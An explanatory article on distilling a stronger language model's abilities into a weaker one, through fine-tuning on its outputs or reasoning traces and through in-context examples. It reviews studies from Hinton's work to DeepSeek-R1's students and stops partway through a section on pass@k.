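# Can a weaker AI model absorb a stronger model's abilities by imitation? Fine-tuning and in-context examples compared

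## What does it mean for one model to learn from another's outputs?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually stronger, and the aim is usually a cheaper model with much of the teacher's ability. Developers who cannot inspect a closed model can still train their own on its answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this use alongside cutting costs. A student can also learn without training if its prompt includes the teacher's answers as worked examples.

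A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, often many billions) and on the prompt, the text that comes before the answer. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which is fluent but as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Further training, which often includes reinforcement learning, turns it into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores its attempts, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

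### Two routes from teacher to student

Supervised imitation starts with a collection of prompts, say ten thousand maths problems. The teacher answers each one. The student then goes through those answers token by token. At every position it computes the probability of the token that the teacher wrote there, given the prompt and the teacher's text so far, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The quantity to minimise is

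$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the teacher's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $q$ the student's probability. Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The terms are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, so the loss is 3.10, and most of it comes from the token that the student found unlikely. Ordinary pretraining on human text minimises exactly the same sum. Only the author of the text is different, which is why anyone who can train a language model at all can do supervised imitation. One oddity of the set-up is that the preceding text is always the teacher's during training, while in use the student has to continue its own.

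To use in-context examples, someone places a few of the same prompts, with the teacher's answers, at the top of the student's prompt and adds a new question below. The student's probability for each token becomes $q(y_t \mid e_1, \dots, e_k, x, y_{<t})$, where $e_1$ to $e_k$ are the examples. The student's weights don't change, so the examples affect its answers only while they are in the prompt. This method needs no access to the weights and no training run, but the prompt has to fit in the length of text the student can read, and the student must process the examples again for every new question (or reuse a stored version of that processing). In their survey, Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge in a model's parameters from knowledge in reusable objects outside it, such as stored demonstrations.

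Context distillation combines the two routes by training a model to behave without a prompt as it, or a teacher, behaves with that prompt. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes how the software company Cursor puts a hint about the desired behaviour into its Composer 2.5 model's context, then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it produces with the hint.

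### The teacher's text and the teacher's probabilities

Training one model on another's outputs predates today's language models. In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil ran unlabelled data through an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, and trained a single neural network on the resulting scores. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, recall that these networks had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and often matched its accuracy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called their version "distillation" and drew attention to the probabilities that a teacher gives to wrong answers. A teacher might give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. Kim and Rush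 (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied distillation to whole sentences in machine translation. They had a trained teacher translate every sentence in the training set, then trained a smaller student on those translations. Language-model developers now practise supervised imitation in the same way.

So a student can learn from the tokens the teacher wrote or from the probabilities behind them, and these are different amounts of information. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, gives a sample output in which Google's Gemini has to label a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The model writes "Neutral", with a log probability of −0.0214. "Positive" stands at −4.8219 and "Negative" at −5.6293. In plain probabilities these are about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A student that trains on the text gets the word "Neutral". A student that trains on the probabilities also gets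 the fact that "Positive" was about twice as likely as "Negative". Its loss sums over the whole vocabulary $V$ at each position, with $p$ for the teacher's probability:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{t} \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

(For a fixed teacher, minimising this is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. On-policy distillation can use the reverse form.) When the teacher is nearly certain, the small probabilities hardly affect the sum. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the teacher's and student's raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution and gives the small probabilities more weight.

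Their experiment on handwritten digits shows most clearly how much the extra information can convey. They removed every 3 from the student's training images and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for images of the other digits. The student got 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set right. After they raised one number in the network, the bias for the answer "3", it got 98.6% right. The student had learned roughly what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Plain labels could not have taught it this, because none of the remaining images was labeled 3.

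Training on text still teaches the student the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher samples each token from its own probabilities, the average of $L_{\text{text}}$ over many samples equals the average of $L_{\text{prob}}$ over the same texts. Text is a noisy sample of the probabilities, and more text reduces the noise. Hinton and colleagues write that training on probabilities provides more information per training case and makes the updates vary less from one case to the next, so less data is often enough.

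The richer signal does not always produce a better student. Kim and Rush scored English-to-German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. A student with 84 million parameters scored 17.6 after training on human translations, 17.7 when the target also included the teacher's word probabilities, and 19.0 after training on the teacher's own translations. The comparison is imperfect because the word-level method used the teacher's probabilities at positions in the human translation, so the student never saw the teacher's own translations. Combining the teacher's probabilities with its translations helped a smaller student with 49 million parameters, which scored 18.8, against 18.1 with the translations alone, but it did not help the larger student.

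When the teacher is behind an API, the interface through which companies sell access to their models, the student's developer gets mostly text. Some APIs also return log probabilities. OpenAI's can give them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, depending on the model, according to *Create chat completion* in its API reference, and Google's limit for Gemini is also 20. Those tokens probably account for most of the probability at most positions, even though the vocabulary contains many thousands. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, therefore slightly overstates the limits when it calls distillation in the technical sense, matching probabilities, impossible through an API. But OpenAI returns log probabilities only for text its own model generates, so a student's developer cannot use them to score the student's attempts.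 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lists log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models of the o3 and o4-mini generation. Anthropic's interface for software written to OpenAI's format ignores requests for them, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Even the text returned through an API is incomplete. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is their step-by-step working, before the final answer. OpenAI returns the reasoning tokens only in encrypted form, according to its *Create a model response*, and Anthropic's own API can return a summary of Claude's reasoning. These limits don't apply to an open-weight teacher, whose weights anyone can download, so the student's developer can compute every probability and read every trace.

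### What "weaker" can mean

The most obvious way for a model to be weaker is to have fewer parameters. Kim and Rush used a teacher with 221 million parameters and students with 84 million and 49 million. A small student may lack the capacity to represent what the teacher computes, however good its training data. But parameter count is an imperfect guide to ability. In Ba and Caruana's speech experiments, a shallow network with about 180 million parameters got 23.6% of speech sounds wrong, while a deeper network of another design, with about 13 million, got 19.5% wrong. Training the shallow network to imitate an ensemble of the deeper ones reduced its error to 20.0%, so much of its weakness came from difficulty learning from the original labels rather than from a limit on what it could represent.

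A student can also be weaker because it has had less training, which is now common at the frontier. According to Hugging Face, the teachers in many 2026 recipes are copies of the student's own base model, each trained further with reinforcement learning in one domain such as maths or code. DeepSeek-V4, for example, learned from a set of such specialists. The student can certainly hold any one teacher's skill, since the two models differ only in the values of their weights. It is less clear whether it can hold all the specialists' skills at once.

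In the third sense, a weaker model is one that uses less computation per answer. OpenAI's interface has a setting for reasoning effort that runs from "none" to "max", so the same model can be stronger or weaker from one request to the next. An older example is the speech recogniser of Hinton and colleagues. Their teacher averaged the predictions of ten models, each with the same design and training data as the student, and its only advantage was that it ran ten networks instead of one. A single model trained on the labels classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and the student 60.8%.

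### What "absorb" can mean, and how to measure it

A claim that a student has absorbed its teacher's ability may mean that the student scores higher on the kind of task it trained on, or that it now succeeds at new tasks that the teacher can do and the examples did not cover. It may also mean that the student agrees with the teacher, giving the same answers whether they are right or wrong. Ba and Caruana point out that a perfect mimic would make all of the teacher's mistakes. Anyone using the student will also want to know whether it has kept its earlier abilities, because training on new text can make a model lose them, which is called forgetting.

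The usual yardstick is the gap recovered, the student's gain divided by the original distance between student and teacher on the same test:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

If a student model rises from 30 to 60 on a maths test where the teacher scores 80, it has gained 30 of a possible 50 points, or recovered 60% of the gap. The measure works for both fine-tuning and in-context examples. With in-context examples, "before" is the student's score without them. In the speech experiment above, the figure is 1.9/2.2, or 86%. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it learned from labels and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher made 67, so the small network recovered 91% of the gap.

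The figure depends heavily on what "before" means. In the older studies, it means a network of the student's size trained on ordinary data, so the difference is meant to isolate what the teacher added. It may not do so fully, because the small digit network had no other protection against overfitting, and another remedy might have produced part of that 91%. For language models, "before" often means the student prior to any imitation. The figure then also includes whatever the student would have gained without the teacher, from the same amount of training on human-written answers.

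A single number can also mislead about performance on the task itself. The table gives three measures for Kim and Rush's larger student. Greedy decoding picks the most likely word at each step, while beam search keeps several candidate translations. Perplexity measures how improbable the human translation is under the model, so lower is better.

| Measure | Student size, trained on human translations | Same size, trained on teacher's translations | Teacher | Gap recovered |
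|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, beam search | 17.6 | 19.0 | 19.5 | 74% |
| BLEU, greedy decoding | 14.7 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 140% |
| Perplexity | 8.2 | 22.7 | 6.7 | −967% |

Depending on the measure, the same student closed three quarters of the gap to its teacher, overtook it, or moved far away from it. Kim and Rush have a plausible explanation. They trained the student on the teacher's best translation rather than on random samples, so it learned to concentrate its probability on one good output. Its top choice held 16.9% of the probability on average, against 0.9% for the network trained on human text. That makes good translations easy to find but leaves little probability for the many other ways a person might have translated the sentence.

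We can't tell from the figure which senses of "absorb" apply. If the invented maths test has 100 questions, the student's 60 right answers and the teacher's 80 may have as few as 40 in common, so the student could be solving 20 problems that the teacher fails. The student's score would also be 60% whether it had learned methods that carry over to physics or only the format of this one test, and even if its translation score had fallen from 70 to 50 during training.

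## Why did early imitation models copy style better than knowledge?

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They used supervised imitation to train GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

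About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the 13B student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the same student did no better than its own base model, and sometimes worse, on every benchmark tested: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and factual questions (Natural Questions). The final version of the paper added grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), with the same result.

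One example shows how both findings can be true. The researchers asked ChatGPT and the student how actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the student's was wrong throughout. It included the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic.

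The student's style was very close to its teacher's. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the base model wrote one 13% of the time. The student wrote one 50% of the time after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% rate for a second answer sampled from ChatGPT. The student picked up an authoritative tone even sooner. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative, compared with 99% of the student's after 20 million tokens.

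### Broad imitation, narrow imitation and larger students

The researchers also trained students on one task at a time. For factual questions, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 question-and-answer pairs modelled on ten seed examples. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, added a second task, for which ChatGPT summarised 200,000 Reddit posts. The researchers tested this student on news articles. The table gives the percentage of factual questions with an exactly matching answer, and ROUGE-1 for the summaries, which measures their word overlap with a reference summary.

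| Student | Training data | Factual questions | Gap recovered | Summaries | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 17 | | 22.1 | |
| 7B | broad | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| 7B | one task | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| 13B | none | 20 | | 27.3 | |
| 13B | broad | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| 13B | one task | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | | 39.9 | |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating one behaviour is far more feasible than imitating a teacher broadly. The results on factual questions support this conclusion. The summarization results support it less clearly, since broad data helped the 7B student almost as much as 200,000 summaries did. The narrow students also probably didn't learn many facts. ChatGPT generated their 6,000 training pairs without seeing the test, so few of those pairs can have contained the test's answers. More likely, the students learned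 to give only a name or date, which exact matching rewards, and drew on what they already knew. Exact matching may also exaggerate the damage from broad training, because a correct answer inside a chatty sentence scores zero. The researchers attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

As the researchers added broad imitation data, up to 150 million tokens, benchmark accuracy stayed flat or fell, and the crowd workers' ratings soon stopped rising. A larger base model helped much more. The 13B student answered five percentage points more of the factual questions than the 7B student after either kind of training. Accuracy on the other benchmarks also rose steadily from 1.5B to 13B, but the 1.5B student was an older model with different pretraining, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

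Another group reported similar results in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on twelve datasets and two mixtures of them. The best scores from the resulting models were 50.6% on MMLU and 40.5% on grade-school maths, while LLaMA 65B scored 58.7% and 50.0% without fine-tuning.

### Why a few examples teach style but not facts

Early imitation models copied style better than knowledge largely because the training loss is a sum over the teacher's tokens, so patterns that recur across many answers have the most influence. Thousands of ChatGPT's answers open with an overview and then break into a list, and all of these examples push the student's weights in the same direction. The date of a particular treaty may appear in one answer or in none. One appearance changes the weights very little, so the student will usually get the date right only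 if it already learned it from many documents in pretraining.

Examples that state facts all give specific, confident answers. If the student model hasn't already learned the fact, the example can teach it to give a specific answer anyway. Gudibande and colleagues, who credit this argument to John Schulman and other researchers, write that developers may even want to avoid imitating better models for this reason. In 2023 the argument was still mostly conjecture.

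In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this directly. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and simple questions built from the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out which answers the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 attempts was correct, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right with all ten sets, with two grades in between. Overall, 36% of the facts were unknown.

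They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Performance on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

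$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. So each unknown example the model learned lowered accuracy by about as much as each known one raised it. The pattern also held, with smaller coefficients, for questions about kinds of fact absent from training.

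The damage to old knowledge is clearest in the model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on held-out questions from the highly known class fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this stopped the decline and raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, fewer than before.

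These experiments used one model, one-line answers and facts from a database, with no teacher model, but their results fit the imitation results closely. Gudibande and colleagues trained for one pass through their data, and Gekhman's model had learned few new facts after five passes or more. That would explain why the students didn't learn ChatGPT's facts. It also suggests that their false answers came more from copying ChatGPT's confidence without its knowledge than from memorising new facts.

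### Does fine-tuning only change the manner of answering?

Days before Gudibande's paper, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, had proposed a general claim of this kind, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that the training that turns it into an assistant teaches it only which format to use with people. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully prepared examples, nearly all from human writers. Crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts, and preferred them to those of a LLaMA 65B trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Adding just 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%, which is hard to explain unless the model could already hold a conversation. Other researchers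 later got a base model to follow instructions using only a well-designed prompt.

Nearly all of LIMA's evidence, though, consists of judgements about which answer is better. Its finding that 16 times more data brought no improvement, for example, rests on ChatGPT's grades for a 7B model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) also measured accuracy in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems with human-written solutions. On new maths problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the answers side by side, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

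The models' formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands. Fine-tuning could also teach new facts. After training on 100 news events from after the model's cutoff, a copy that had already been trained on multi-step questions correctly answered 55% of the indirect questions about those events, up from 27%. So fine-tuning can do more than change style when the data focuses on what the model is meant to learn. These experiments don't show how much of that a teacher model could supply, since the maths solutions came from people.

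A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the maths examples only taught the model to apply skills it already had. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this dispute into a measurement. They ask how much information someone must add to a model with weights $\theta$ before it reaches a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$:

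$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program $P$, whose length is measured in bits, can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Models with only pretraining typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to get the best scores, while models with further training needed far shorter programs.

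On this evidence, pretraining gives a model the potential for the ability, and later training makes that ability much easier to elicit. Fine-tuning can therefore make a student model more accurate even when it already had most of the underlying skill.

### Which of the 2023 findings have lasted

Within weeks, new results challenged the broadest claim, that imitating ChatGPT in general leaves problem-solving unchanged. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT conversations, its maths score rose from 14.5% to 27.0%, its MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.3% and its programming score from 28.6% to 34.1%. The MMLU gain may partly reflect prompt format, because they gave the model no worked examples, while Gudibande and colleagues gave five. Format can't explain the maths gain, since both groups included worked examples in their maths prompts. The trained model still closed only 20% of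 the gap with ChatGPT in maths and 9% in programming. Gudibande and colleagues also softened their conclusion. They called model imitation "a false promise" in their 2023 abstract, but wrote in the 2024 version that it helps with following instructions but falls short in many ways.

Much of the pessimism about imitation depended on the training data, because most imitation datasets of the time had short answers with little or no working. In Wang's comparison, a dataset of 100,000 examples with human-written reasoning steps raised the maths score to 40.0%, well above what ShareGPT achieved, and student models later trained on teachers' long reasoning traces gained far more. Coverage was also thin. When Gudibande and colleagues sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by hand, 16% were about coding, 4% asked for summaries, and there was no category for maths. Their largest dataset was also several thousand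 times smaller than the trillion tokens used to pretrain LLaMA 13B.

The students were weak by later standards, so fine-tuning had little ability to draw out. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 13B on the same mixture they had used for the first LLaMA. The newer model had about the same number of parameters but twice the pretraining, and it scored 53.0% in maths, against 40.5% for its predecessor. This supports the 2023 paper's advice to build better base models, but it also means that imitation can achieve more as base models improve.

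The finding about rare facts has held up better. Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues that comes close to imitating a better-informed teacher. One model was trained on a pretrained model's text, and another on text from a version of that pretrained model that could look things up. The second became less factual, probably because the looked-up text contained facts the second model didn't know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the harm spreads because models that have just learned a new fact become more likely to produce its answer in unrelated contexts. To limit this problem, Meta's developers kept Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with what the model knew from pretraining.

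### Why raters misjudge imitation models

A crowd worker comparing two answers can see fluency and structure at a glance, but checking an answer about reinforcement learning takes expertise or time, and the worker may have neither. Gudibande's study also left coding out of its prompts because the crowd workers couldn't reliably review it, although errors might have been easier to expose there. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowd workers' error reports with those of experts and found that the crowd workers caught fewer of the factual errors when the text was more assertive.

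AI judges have much the same weakness. In Gudibande's study, GPT-4's ratings followed the crowd workers' but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. In Wang's study, GPT-4 compared each student with an older OpenAI model, and the student's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. The 13B student trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the time, while a 65B student trained on a broader mixture won only 61.8%, even though it scored 59% in maths and the smaller student scored 27%. Better human raters seem to help. Wang's team recruited 18 researchers and students, whose verdicts largely agreed with the benchmarks. They found one 65B student's answers acceptable more often than those of a 7B student that GPT-4 had ranked higher.

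Newer AI judges still have this problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with measures of world knowledge, safety or instruction-following. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), researchers varied how research ideas were presented and had four general-purpose models judge them. The models' scores shifted with the style and distinguished strong ideas from weak ones poorly. A purpose-built judge distinguished them much better but was only slightly less sensitive to style.

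## What does training on a stronger model's reasoning add?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before each answer, and six smaller models trained on its output. The smaller models were far better at maths and programming than the imitation models of 2023, although DeepSeek trained them by ordinary supervised imitation. They started from stronger base models, but their training text also included R1's reasoning, not just its answers.

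### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a student model has to learn to multiply 47 by 36. If the training text gives only the answer, the student has to predict "1,692" straight after the question. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has very little computation available for the whole multiplication. A reasoning trace might instead give the steps 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282, and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. Each step is much easier to predict because the earlier results are already in the text. A student that gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time gets the final answer right about 73% of the time, even if it could almost never predict that answer directly.

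Reasoning traces also repeat the same steps across problems, so a method can appear in the training text as often as ChatGPT's style did. The product of 47 and 36 may appear only once in a dataset, but thousands of worked problems split a number into tens and units.

Errors add up over long traces. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake, so it needs to notice mistakes and recover from them. Human-written solutions are little help here, since people usually write down only the steps that worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that human answers often leave out explicit reflection and verification. In one of the paper's examples, an early version of the DeepSeek-R1 model squares both sides of an equation twice, writes "Wait", and goes back over its steps from the start. A student trained on such text learns what to write after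 a false start, which partly makes up for never seeing its own mistakes during supervised imitation.

A model seems to gain more from going back over its earlier work than from starting again. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 9.3% right when it answered each problem once and 13.4% when its most common answer out of 64 was counted. DeepSeek-R1, which rechecks its work as it reasons, got 79.8% right answering once. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

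In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) ran a more controlled test. Two open-weight teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, answered questions in maths, science, medicine and common sense. From each teacher, the researchers kept about 283,000 reasoning traces that led to the right answer. They trained students on the full traces, on versions that another model had shortened, or on the answers alone. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the Qwen teacher's students answered correctly. The researchers trained these students with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

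| Student | Full traces | Shortened traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Students trained on full traces scored 7 to 14 percentage points higher than students trained on bare answers. Part of that advantage probably comes from computation at test time, because a student trained on traces writes its own trace for each new question and so uses far more computation than one that answers at once. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from any improvement in the student's knowledge or methods.

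Longer traces aren't necessarily better, though. The gpt-oss teacher's traces were about half as long as the Qwen teacher's, but its students did as well or better. The Llama student, for example, scored 70.4% after training on the gpt-oss traces. Weaker students trained on the Qwen teacher's traces sometimes hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek's dataset had 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest general tasks such as writing. The company used it to fine-tune four Qwen models and two Llama models. It left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow, to show what imitation could do by itself. The table shows the results from *DeepSeek-R1* as percentages. MATH-500 contains competition problems easier than AIME's, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench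 tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
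| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o in maths by a wide margin but did much worse in science and programming. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This fits the finding that models learn few facts by imitation, since science questions depend on knowledge that a model with 1.5 billion parameters may never have stored.

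DeepSeek does not report the students' scores before training, so estimating how much of the gap they closed requires a baseline from another source. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the assistant version of the 32B student's base model, scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. If the student had started from these scores, it would have closed 86% of the gap to its teacher on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA. These figures are rough, because the two teams' test procedures differed and DeepSeek started from the base version. Still, they are far higher than the 20% of the gap in maths that LLaMA 13B closed in 2023 by imitating ChatGPT's conversations.

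DeepSeek also trained the distilled student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning without a teacher. After over 10,000 steps on maths, programming and science problems, with rewards for correct answers, this model scored 26 points lower than the distilled student on AIME and 17 points lower on LiveCodeBench. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward good attempts that the model already makes, and a weak model makes few of them on hard problems, whereas a teacher can supply complete solutions. DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7B model are consistent with this. As the answers got longer, the model began to repeat itself, and its AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully.

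This result comes from one reinforcement learning recipe from early 2025, and better recipes may narrow the difference. It also leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which is most of the total. The students were cheap to train only because DeepSeek-R1 already existed, and DeepSeek-R1 got its own ability from reinforcement learning on a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concludes that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

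### How the gains grow with data

Muennighoff's team showed that a student can improve substantially with far fewer than 800,000 examples. From a pool of 59,000 questions, they chose 1,000 for difficulty, diversity and quality, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a Google Gemini model's reasoning traces for those questions. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50%. The Gemini teacher scored 60%, so the student closed 70% of the gap.

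They then made the student think for longer by appending the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its reasoning trace. This often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. The score rose from 50% to 57%, or by two problems out of 30, with no further training. So one of the things the student had gained was the ability to use extra thinking time.

The choice of examples mattered a good deal. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool brought the student to only 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 brought it to 53.3%, one problem more than the chosen 1,000. The chosen 1,000 traces also improved a 32B Qwen model about as much as DeepSeek's 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which ended at 47.0%. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5-32B, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of how much information a good trace contains.

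Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found that gains continue well past a few thousand examples, at least for smaller students. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a dataset of traces, and accuracy kept rising as they scaled the best version up to 1.2 million examples. They didn't need a new question for every example, because having the teacher answer the same question up to 16 times also worked well. Their 7B student scored 53% on AIME 2025, 51% on LiveCodeBench and 54% on GPQA Diamond, between 15 and 21 points more than DeepSeek's 7B student on each. The dataset was only 50% larger than DeepSeek's, so better data and a different teacher must account for much of the improvement, though the students also started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

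A plausible reading of the two projects is that a strong student needs only a few examples to start reasoning at length, while a weaker one still has a lot to learn from additional examples. In both cases, the gain per example is largest at the start.

These scores are from the first half of 2025, and students have improved since. By 2026 the best open reasoning models with 4 billion parameters were outperforming several with 32 billion. Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *How distillation is used today* that developers now train on a teacher's traces mainly to get a model started on reasoning, particularly in a domain that is new to it. The datasets contain around a million prompts, and developers follow up with more data generation, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. Students trained only on traces, like DeepSeek's, are therefore no longer a good guide to how capable a finished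 model can be, but they are still the cleanest evidence of what the traces contribute.

### Is the ability new, or was it already there?

If 1,000 examples are enough to make a model good at competition maths, the model probably didn't learn the maths from those examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem before fine-tuning and see whether it ever succeeds.

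Researchers call the resulting measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

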